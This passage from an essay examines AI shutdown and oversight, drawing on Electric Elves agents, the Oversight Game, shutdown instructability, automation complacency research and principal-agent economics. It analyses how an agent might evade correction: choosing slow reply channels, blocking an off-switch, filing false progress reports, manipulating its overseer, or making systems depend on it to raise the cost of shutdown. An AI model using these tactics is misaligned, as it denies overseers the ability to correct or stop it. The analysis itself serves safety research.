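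- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

None of these agents resisted its user. The learned rules did not account for how much harm a wrong decision would do, and each postponement looked reasonable because the agent did not plan beyond it.

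### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers that may include steps to extend the deadline, such as postponing the meeting. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, and if there is no answer in five minutes, let the agent decide". The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to reply, how much waiting would harm the team, and the drawbacks of extending the deadline.

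Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Reply times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next few seconds is the same however long the agent has already waited. A delay of *t* minutes lowers the value of the decision by t²/4, so each further minute lowers it by more than the last.

While the agent waits, a reply arrives at a rate of one half per minute and improves the decision by 4, so waiting gains an expected 2 a minute. At time *t*, the loss from delay is growing by t/2 a minute. The gain and loss are equal when t/2 = 2, so the agent should wait 4 minutes and then decide if no reply has come.

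| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 8 |
| Ask, and decide after 5 minutes | 8.25 |
| Ask, and decide after 4 minutes | 8.27 |

The five-minute limit works well here, but not when the stakes change. If the agent's decision were worth −20, perhaps because it might cancel a meeting with the director, waiting would gain 15 a minute and the agent should wait for half an hour. That would be worth 8.0, compared with 6.1 for deciding after five minutes. Slow replies shorten the best wait. Users took about five minutes to answer a message on their office computer but an hour on a handheld device. With an average reply time of an hour and the original values, the agent should wait only eight seconds, which in practice means not asking.

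The best strategy also depends on how the losses from delay grow over time. If each minute of delay added a steady loss of 1, waiting would always gain more than it lost, and the agent should never take the decision back. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the Electric Elves, they expected losses to accelerate as people sat waiting in the meeting room, so most of the best strategies ended with the agent deciding.

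Postponing the meeting can be better than either waiting or deciding. Suppose that after four minutes without a reply the agent can postpone the meeting by four minutes, which resets the cost of delay to its starting rate. This puts the agent back where it began, with an expected value of 8.27 rather than the 6 it would get by deciding, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.27. If every postponement cost the same, the agent would face the same choice four minutes later and postpone again, as one Friday agent did almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues made each further postponement cost more and ruled out a fourth.

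### Planning with an MDP

A fixed time limit cannot adapt when a user leaves the office halfway through the wait. The new Friday therefore treated each meeting as an MDP with 2,800 states, defined by details including the time, the user's location and any reply. Its actions included asking, waiting, postponing, and announcing that the user would or would not attend. Solving the MDP gave the best action for each state, so the strategy changed as the user moved.

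The agents did not repeat any of the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements itself. These results come from successive versions of one system, and the three researchers were among its users, so they are better evidence that the method could work than that it was the best available. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

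Surprisingly, as the researchers raised the penalty for postponing, the number of states in which the solution had Friday ask its user rose and then fell. The user's opinion was worth the interruption only at intermediate penalties, because a mistake did little harm when the penalty was low, and Friday could safely rule out postponing when it was very high.

Users also wanted to overrule the calculation. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid states or actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or acting without permission in the last five minutes before a meeting. The software then removed any earlier action that might lead to a forbidden state, much as a shield does. Ten rules, pooled from all the users, eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and made planning faster. A rule that forces the agent to ask sets a limit of zero on acting alone, as a constrained MDP can, so an office was already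 using part of what constrained MDPs offer the shutdown problem every day in 2000.

### Compared with the off-switch game

The off-switch game has an even closer relative from 1999. Scerri and colleagues describe LookOut, a calendar program by Eric Horvitz that could act for its user, do nothing, or open a dialogue. It chose by comparing expected values, which depended on how likely the user was to have a particular goal. The robot in the off-switch game has the same three options and the same kind of uncertainty. But LookOut used its dialogue to get advice, and Horvitz did not ask whether the program would let its user switch it off.

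An overseer with perfect judgement can lose control just by replying slowly, which neither LookOut nor the off-switch game accounts for. In the flight example, acting is worth 2, and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6 if they reply immediately. Suppose each minute of delay reduces the value of waiting by 1. If the person takes 2 minutes on average, waiting is worth 4, so the robot waits. If they take 5 minutes, waiting is worth 1, so the robot books the flight.

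The older model handles delay by letting the agent decide if the person hasn't replied within a time limit, which is a doubtful solution for a stop button. With a four-minute limit, the agent decides before the person has replied about 13 per cent of the time. This is reasonable when the question is whether to hold a meeting. But if the person was about to say "stop", it is the failure that shutdown research is meant to prevent, even though the agent has not disobeyed anyone. Within the same model, designers can remedy this by making the agent's fallback harmless, such as holding off on the action, whenever such a fallback exists.

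### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, return to the question of when an agent should ask. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides at each step whether the agent acts on its plan or asks. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The plan goes ahead | The plan goes ahead |
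| Agent asks | The plan goes ahead | The person can change the plan or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can intervene only if the agent asks, so there is no shutdown button that works without the agent's cooperation. They rule out any other override to isolate what would lead an agent to defer when nobody can force it to.

Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some state, the person is no worse off. It depends on two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which a change in one player's behaviour alone changes that player's value and a single shared score by the same amount. Each player's value is then the shared score plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. The second condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption,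 is that the person's remainder does not fall when the agent asks less often.

Suppose acting instead of asking raises the agent's value by 2. The agent's remainder depends only on the person, who has not changed, so the shared score must have risen by 2. The person's value therefore rises by 2 plus any change in their remainder, and the second condition requires that change not to be negative. Without that condition, the remainder might fall by 3, perhaps because the person would have learned something useful from being asked, and the person would be worse off by 1.

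The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The guarantee is then nearly a tautology, because anything good for one is equally good for the other. Overman and Bayati build such a reward from a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that, if safe behaviour is possible, some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action with the least oversight, and that neither the agent nor the person can do better by switching to another safe policy.

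They also analyse a version in which the two rewards differ and overseeing always shuts the agent down. For this version, they assume that the person has at least as much to gain as the agent from letting the plan go ahead. The shutdown problem concerns an agent that wants to finish a task the person would rather stop, which breaks this assumption.

A small conflict of interest weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ at any step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to acting, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40, or 400 times the difference allowed at one step. The bound is therefore of little use for agents that plan far ahead.

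Overman and Bayati tested the game in a gridworld and on 144 simulated tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In the second test, one language model learned when to ask and another, standing in for the person, learned when to oversee. On tasks held back from training, the first asked in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the second oversaw at similar rates. Both models learned from the same reward, which penalised harm in states the designers had marked as risky. The test shows that two learners can coordinate without communicating, but not how well tired or distracted people would oversee.

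Overman and Bayati present their game as a generalisation of the off-switch game and do not cite the work on levels of automation or the Electric Elves. They model a person who also chooses and learns, whereas Scerri and colleagues modelled only the probability that the person would reply. But replies in Overman and Bayati's game always arrive within the same step, so it does not address how long an agent should wait.

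### What the older work took for granted

Scerri and colleagues assumed that the user's answer was correct and that the agent estimated everyone's interests correctly. The second assumption matters most when the agent overrates its own decision. If the agent in the worked example values its decision at 9.5 when it is really worth 6, it will wait 30 seconds instead of 4 minutes, and the team will get 6.8 on average instead of 8.3. If it values its decision at 10 or more, it will never ask. Users of the Electric Elves could correct such an error by adding a rule. Friday had no incentive to stop them, because its MDP covered a single meeting and contained no action that affected the rules.

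They also assumed that the agent gained nothing from keeping control. Friday's reward counted the team's time, the value of the meeting and the annoyance of a message, but nothing for making the decision itself. Suppose the agent in the worked example gained an extra 3 whenever it made the decision. Its own decision would then be worth 9, waiting would gain only 0.5 a minute, and it would wait for one minute. With an extra 4 or more, it would not ask at all.

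An agent with such a stake could also keep to the four-minute limit and still get its way by choosing the channel on which a reply was less likely to arrive in time. A message to the office computer, where the average reply time is five minutes, has a 55 per cent chance of an answer within the limit, while a message to the handheld device has a 6 per cent chance. Scerri and colleagues treat the reply time as a fact about the user that the agent has to plan around, as a control engineer treats a disturbance. They did not need to guard against an agent that preferred the slower channel.

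## Do corrigibility proposals assume an unrealistic overseer?

Scerri and colleagues could assume that a user's answer was correct, because people usually know whether they are coming to a meeting. The overseer of an AI agent has a harder job, because they may have to notice a mistake that nobody has pointed out, in work they did not do, after weeks in which nothing went wrong.

### What each proposal asks of the person

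*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. The person needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise a risk (epistemic access), self-control, which a tired or drunk person lacks, and the wish to do the job properly (fitting intentions). A working stop button provides only the first. Corrigibility proposals differ in how far they assume the other three.

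| Proposal | What the person has to do | If they do it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | Interrupt, for any reason or none | The agent still learns the uninterrupted task |
| Thornley's three conditions | Press a button | The agent still stops when they press, and carries on when they don't |
| Thorstad's version | Request shutdown mainly when something is wrong | Requests are weaker evidence, so the agent has less reason to heed them |
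| Off-switch game | Decide well enough for waiting to pay | The robot bypasses them |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives, with guaranteed benefit | Refuse whenever refusal has the higher expected value | The agent stays corrigible, but people may end up worse off |
| Oversight Game | Check the plan when the agent asks and the risk is real | A dangerous plan goes ahead |
| Shutdown instructability | Request shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse | The agent does not meet the definition |

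Safe interruptibility and Thornley's conditions would still hold if the overseer pressed the button at random, because they concern only the agent. A guarantee that people will be better off also requires an overseer with good judgement.

### A person who is kept able to judge

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt put that person into the definition. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

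1. **Obedience.** Whenever the person requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down. This must hold even in situations where the person would not in fact have made the request.
2. **Vigilance.** The agent's behaviour leaves the person vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent carry on has a lower expected value than stopping it. A vigilant person may also request shutdown when there is no need.
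3. **Caution.** On average, shutting the agent down leaves the person no worse off than some neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at 0.

An agent that meets all three conditions cannot harm the person on average. Whenever stopping is better, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and by the third condition, always shutting down has a value of at least 0.

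With the odds from the flight example, the agent's plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Shutting down is worth 0. A vigilant person who can tell good plans from bad gets 6 on average. One who also stops half of the good plans is still vigilant and gets 3. A vigilant person who can see nothing of the plan may let every plan through, because carrying on is worth 2 on average. But if a bad plan would lose 100, carrying on is worth −34 on average, and that person has to stop every plan.

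A person can therefore be vigilant while knowing little, but they must judge correctly how reliable their information is. The expected value depends on the agent's real behaviour, not on the person's beliefs about it. Someone who believes a false progress report and lets the agent continue when the true expected value is negative is not vigilant.

The condition of caution rules out cases where the agent obeys every request and the person judges correctly, but the person still loses. Suppose an agent has taken over a firm's payroll and nobody else can run it. The person would lose 10 if the agent carried on and 20 if it stopped, so a vigilant person lets it carry on and loses 10.

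Carey and Everitt compare this with shutdown alignment, under which the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Shutdown alignment would suit overseers who cannot watch all the time. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The chatbot stops exactly when the user would have wanted, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would do worse than one that had shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are necessary and sufficient for an agent to remain at least as good as a shut-down one after such changes of mind, provided the changes don't undermine the person's vigilance.

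The older proposals achieve shutdown instructability only by making assumptions about the person. Indifference methods adjust the agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing a shutdown request. They give the agent no reason to keep the person informed, and they need the assumption that an agent with no stake in the request will leave the person vigilant. In the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's values by watching them. Carey and Everitt's result for this framework needs a person who never requests shutdown unnecessarily, but a vigilant person can still make that mistake.

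Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward with the three conditions as constraints. Its weakness is that vigilance and caution depend on what the person truly values. A developer who could write those values down could have the agent maximise them directly and would have much less use for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, agents trained to spell out the consequences of their proposals, and tools that detect lying. They expect some of these to fall short, because the definition requires vigilance with probability one.

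### What automation does to its operators

Human factors researchers have long doubted that anyone can be that vigilant. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

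She cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working.

Taking over is hard because unused skills decay. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have lost the skill to run the plant by hand, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which a supervisor who has to step in suddenly cannot do.

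Bainbridge's most awkward point for shutdown research is that people cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it weighs more factors, faster and more accurately than they can. They can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, and she called this "an impossible task". Someone overseeing an agent more capable than themselves is in the same position, however well the shutdown button works.

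Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested one of these effects. Their 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

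After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first empirical evidence that "complacency", a decline in monitoring when automation behaves predictably, affects performance. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it very well and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so the poor monitoring came from divided attention. This does not contradict Bainbridge, whose half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, but it does suggest giving the overseer nothing else to do, a remedy that her argument would not suggest. Few people who use an AI agent would accept that, since they use it so that they can do something else.

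In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave participants a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, which then failed. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on around them, took longer to make decisions after the failure. The more control participants had kept, the less awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This is a reason to design for the middle levels of automation.

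In a 2010 review of such research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They likewise found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

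### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failures in people who oversee AI agents. Each of their 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that failed the automatic checks because of a visible defect, and one that passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

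In the first round, participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 per cent). After seeing how their three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51 per cent) in the second round. The visible defects are not a comparable test of detection, because a comment pointed out the problem and nobody could hand in the work until the checks passed.

Participants' confidence was little help in spotting the misses, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect got past them. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. Two more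 participants fixed theirs in other ways.

A program for keeping a running total of a member's charges shows why generic checks fell short. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75 per cent of the time but the hardest of the six only 8 per cent, so the averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

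Dissanayake and colleagues also found a result that may parallel the 1993 one. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, one success may be enough to relax an overseer alerted by a failure.

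These were short laboratory tasks, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Other conditions favoured the overseers, who wore glasses that recorded their gaze, had been warned about the checks, and saw their results halfway through. That feedback may partly explain the improvement in the second round, and people who use agents at work often won't get it.

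A robot in the off-switch game would still defer to people like these if they, like the lax overseer, blocked good work rarely enough. Participants missed 61 per cent of the silent defects overall, so they would approve most of the bad work.

### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem grows with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who face one approval request after another stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Overseers also hand over the work that kept their skills sharp, so they become less able to judge the requests they do read.

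The third step of the argument concerns training, where developers often treat user approval as a sign of success. Suppose an agent can describe a plan in a plain report that lists its doubts or a smooth one that omits them, and tired users approve 70 per cent of plans with the plain report and 90 per cent with the smooth one. Training on approvals would then favour the smooth report, even though the plans are identical and nobody intended to mislead anyone. The next group of users would have less information for judging the agent's plans.

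Mitchell and colleagues support the first two steps with research on earlier automation, studies of people using generative AI, and users' own accounts. They present the third as a potential loop, and nobody has yet followed a group of overseers and an agent through it. Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit the second step, since beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. But that compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined.

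Approval rates alone cannot show whether users are reviewing carefully, because a user who approves 95 per cent of requests may have stopped paying attention or may have an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, and planting known errors to see who catches them. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

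### Can institutions fix the overseer separately?

A defender of corrigibility can reply that none of this concerns the agent. Under the four requirements of Soares and colleagues, the agent must not resist, deceive or disable anything, and it can meet them even if the people around it are inattentive. On this view, AI researchers should build an agent that does not interfere, and employers and regulators should look after the overseers, just as a firm that makes brakes does not have to train drivers.

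Much of the evidence supports this division of labour. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues add breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and a rule that nobody should approve work they benefit from. An employer could adopt all of these without changing the agent.

The division breaks down when the agent's ordinary behaviour determines how hard the overseer's job is. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing 40 changes a day would take more than seven hours. An agent that made 200 changes a day would make careful review impossible even if it concealed nothing. In Faas and colleagues' workshop, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's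 marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective.

Some proposals also make the agent's behaviour depend on the quality of its overseer. The robot in the off-switch game stops deferring once it expects the person to err too often, so fatigue can impair an overseer's judgement and also make the robot stop deferring. If developers train the agent on overseers' approvals, inattentive overseers also affect what it learns.

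Carey and Everitt build this dependence into their definition. Shutdown instructability is a joint property of an agent and a person, so the same agent may have it with one overseer but not another. An agent that had to keep its overseer vigilant would need to notice when they were struggling and respond. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to manipulate someone into being vigilant if other benefits outweigh the harm. An agent might, for example, exaggerate dangers to keep its overseer nervous.

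Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously" requires less of the agent. A coding agent could list the requirements its tests had not covered, which would have pointed participants towards the missing refunds. This goes beyond not interfering, but Soares and colleagues already wanted a corrigible agent to report broken safety measures. If the overseer counts as one of those measures, perhaps the agent should also report receiving approval for a 30-page plan two seconds after sending it.

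When nobody can keep up with a system, an institution can stop relying on a person's attention. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and corrects them afterwards or sets policy. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. Engineers use fixed limits for fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise. Such limits are hard to set for a general-purpose agent because, as with shields, nobody can list everything it might do.

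### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and override or disregard those outputs. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias, a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

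The stop-button clause resembles fail-safe design and has the same difficulty, since an agent halfway through a job may have no safe state to stop in. The clause on automation bias is weaker, because people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects. Manheim and Homewood object more generally that the Act asserts without evidence that human oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight.

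The Act separates the machine from its overseer less cleanly than the defender of corrigibility would. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and another article requires the organisations that use them to appoint competent, trained overseers with the authority to act. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026), an amending law has postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

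Once the duties apply, an inspector will be able to test a stop button by pressing it, but testing whether the overseers would press it in time is harder. That would probably mean planting errors and counting how many the overseers miss.

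## Does economics already have a theory of agents that resist correction?

Human factors researchers study people who watch over machines that have no interest in the outcome, whereas economists have long studied people who rely on someone with interests of their own. When a shareholder relies on a manager, for example, economists call the shareholder the principal and the manager the agent. The principal-agent problem is how the principal can get the agent to act in her interest when she cannot see everything he does.

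### A small contract

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort or work hard. The principal sees the result but not the effort.

| Agent's choice | Cost to the agent | Chance of a result worth 1 | Chance of a result worth 7 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
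| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Hard work | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

A contract sets a payment for each result. Under the participation constraint, the agent must do at least as well by taking the job as by declining it. Under the incentive constraint, the agent must do at least as well by making the choice the principal wants as by making any other.

Suppose she pays 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. Hard work earns the agent 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 0.5, and moderate effort earns him 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, since a slightly higher payment would make him prefer it too. He therefore works hard, and she keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, the most any contract can leave her. If she also paid 1 for a result worth 1, moderate effort would earn him 1 and hard work only 0.67, so he would choose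 moderate effort. If she could see his effort, she could pay him 2 for working hard and keep 4.

The same constraints apply to the button example. If the designer pays the agent *s* whenever people stop it, leaving the button alone is worth 6 + 0.4*s*. Blocking it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone if *s* is at least 7.5. If the agent can also press the button itself, for a deduction of 1, it will do so once *s* is above about 11.7. A payment between these limits removes the incentives to block the button and to press it, and a payment of exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent to whether people press it. For a task worth *V*, the limits are *V* − 2.5 and about *V* + 1.7, so the payment has to rise with the value of the task.

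Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991 that no payment based on results can induce an action if some mixture of the agent's other actions produces each result with the same probability and takes less effort on average. Suppose that careful work and a false progress report would both reduce the chance that anyone presses the button to 0.1, and that the report takes less effort. If the payment depends only on whether the button is pressed, no payment will make the agent prefer careful work. The overseer would have to measure something else, for instance by auditing the report.

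### Rewarding what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores to introduce a model of jobs with several parts. Opponents fear that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, factory workers on piece rates may produce more while taking less care of shared machines.

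Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between production and maintenance, and the result is worth the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split yields 25. If the employer can measure only production and pays a bonus for it, the worker spends all ten hours on production and the result is 0. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to neglect maintenance and can split the time as asked. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when good measures of output are available and people respond strongly to bonuses. A fixed wage does require a worker who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

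An overseer can usually measure whether an AI agent finishes its task, but not how well the agent keeps them informed. A strong reward for finishing therefore draws effort away from honest reporting. It also increases the gain from blocking the button, which is 0.4*V* − 1 in the button example. With a reward below 2.5, the agent would leave the button alone, but it might also give up on difficult tasks.

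Employers can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the one they want. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom to do personal business at work than an official on a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, developers should give an agent fewer permissions when its work is hard to judge.

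### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Contracts also fail because nobody can foresee everything. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract does not mention it. The mine can supply cheap, high-ash coal and demand a high price for anything better, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive.

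If the power plant had bought the mine, it could have ordered the mine's manager to produce cleaner coal and replaced the manager if they refused. Sanford Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used in any situation the contract doesn't cover. They called this the residual control right.

An off-switch provides a right of this kind. A designer cannot list every situation in which an agent should stop, just as the power plant could not list every impurity. A complete list would leave nothing to decide, and Hart points out that control rights do not matter when contracts are complete.

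The right also has drawbacks. A mine manager who needs the owner's permission to try an idea, and expects the owner to take part of the gain, has less reason to think of one. The right is of little use if nobody can replace the manager, just as an off-switch is of little use to a firm if only an AI agent can run its payroll.

Hart accepts that the theory has a weak foundation. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that rational parties could often manage without ownership by writing a game into the contract. One side states its costs, the other may challenge the statement, and whoever turns out to be wrong pays a large fine. Hart knows of no real contract that does this and concludes that people are not fully rational. Such a game would not help most overseers of AI agents, because the challenger must be able to recognise a false statement.

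### The manager who keeps the company going

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied the idea of control rights to a manager and an investor. The manager has no money of her own, and she gets private benefits from running the company, such as status and the satisfaction of pursuing her own vision.

Suppose that in a bad year the company is worth 20 to the investor if it carries on and 40 if he sells its assets, and that staying in charge is worth 15 to the manager. Selling is better overall, by 40 to 35, but a manager with control would carry on unless the investor paid her at least 15 to stop. In a good year, carrying on is worth 60 to the investor and selling is worth 65. Carrying on is now better overall, by 75 to 65, but an investor with control would sell, and the manager could not afford to pay him the 5 he would lose by carrying on. The manager should therefore have control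 in good years and the investor in bad ones. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg later found that venture capital contracts often work this way. For example, investors may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level.

Economists thus had a formal model of an agent with an incentive to resist shutdown more than twenty years before Soares and colleagues wrote about shutdown buttons. The remedy resembles a trip in a chemical plant, since a measurable sign of trouble transfers the decision to someone else. But in the economic model, the transfer always works. The manager can bargain over control while she has it, but she has no equivalent of blocking the button once the contract gives control to the investor. In practice, courts and company law enforce the transfer.

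### The right to decide and the power to decide

A person can hold a right without being able to use it well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In the paper's model, a subordinate looks for a project and proposes one to his boss, who may also investigate and can always overrule him. If she learns the relevant facts, she chooses the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves his proposal, because it would benefit her on average and a project she picked blindly might be a disaster.

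A boss who learns the facts 20 per cent of the time therefore approves whatever her subordinate proposes the other 80 per cent of the time, so he makes four out of five decisions even though she has formal authority over all of them. She is making the best choice she can with what she knows, unlike supervisors who stop checking because they are tired or complacent.

Checking more often can make her worse off. Suppose her favourite project is worth 10 to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 8 to her on average. If she never checks and he always finds a project, she gets 8. Now suppose she checks enough to learn the facts 20 per cent of the time, and the risk of being overruled discourages him, so he finds a project only 80 per cent of the time. She then gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 8 = 7.12 on average, before counting the effort of checking.

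Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking always improves behaviour. Blocking an off-switch is more like embezzlement than like proposing an unpopular project, so their model is not a reason to check less for tampering.

Sometimes a boss lets a subordinate start work without approval but keeps the right to stop it later, at a cost. This arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole compare to impeaching a president, is the part of their model that most resembles an off-switch. Suppose stopping the work costs the boss 5, and a better project would gain her 3 in minor matters and 12 in major ones. She will intervene only in major matters. An agent that wanted to avoid intervention altogether could raise the cost of stopping it above 12 without disabling the switch, perhaps by making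 other systems depend on it.

The subordinate may also prefer to withhold information that would make the boss's own checks easier. If she learns the facts, she chooses her favourite project, which gives him a fraction β of his best outcome. If she doesn't, he gets his best outcome whenever he has found a project, which happens with probability *e*. He gains by informing her only if β is greater than *e*. A subordinate who finds a project 90 per cent of the time and has a β of 0.6 will keep quiet. The more capable he is, the closer his interests have to be to hers before he gains by informing her.

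Garber and colleagues found that an AI with the same aims as a person may bypass them because it knows something they don't. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's has a reason to maintain such a gap in knowledge. A subordinate might also submit a proposal that the boss would reject just before a deadline, so that she has little time to look into it, although she might learn to be suspicious of late proposals.

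### A reward as an incomplete contract

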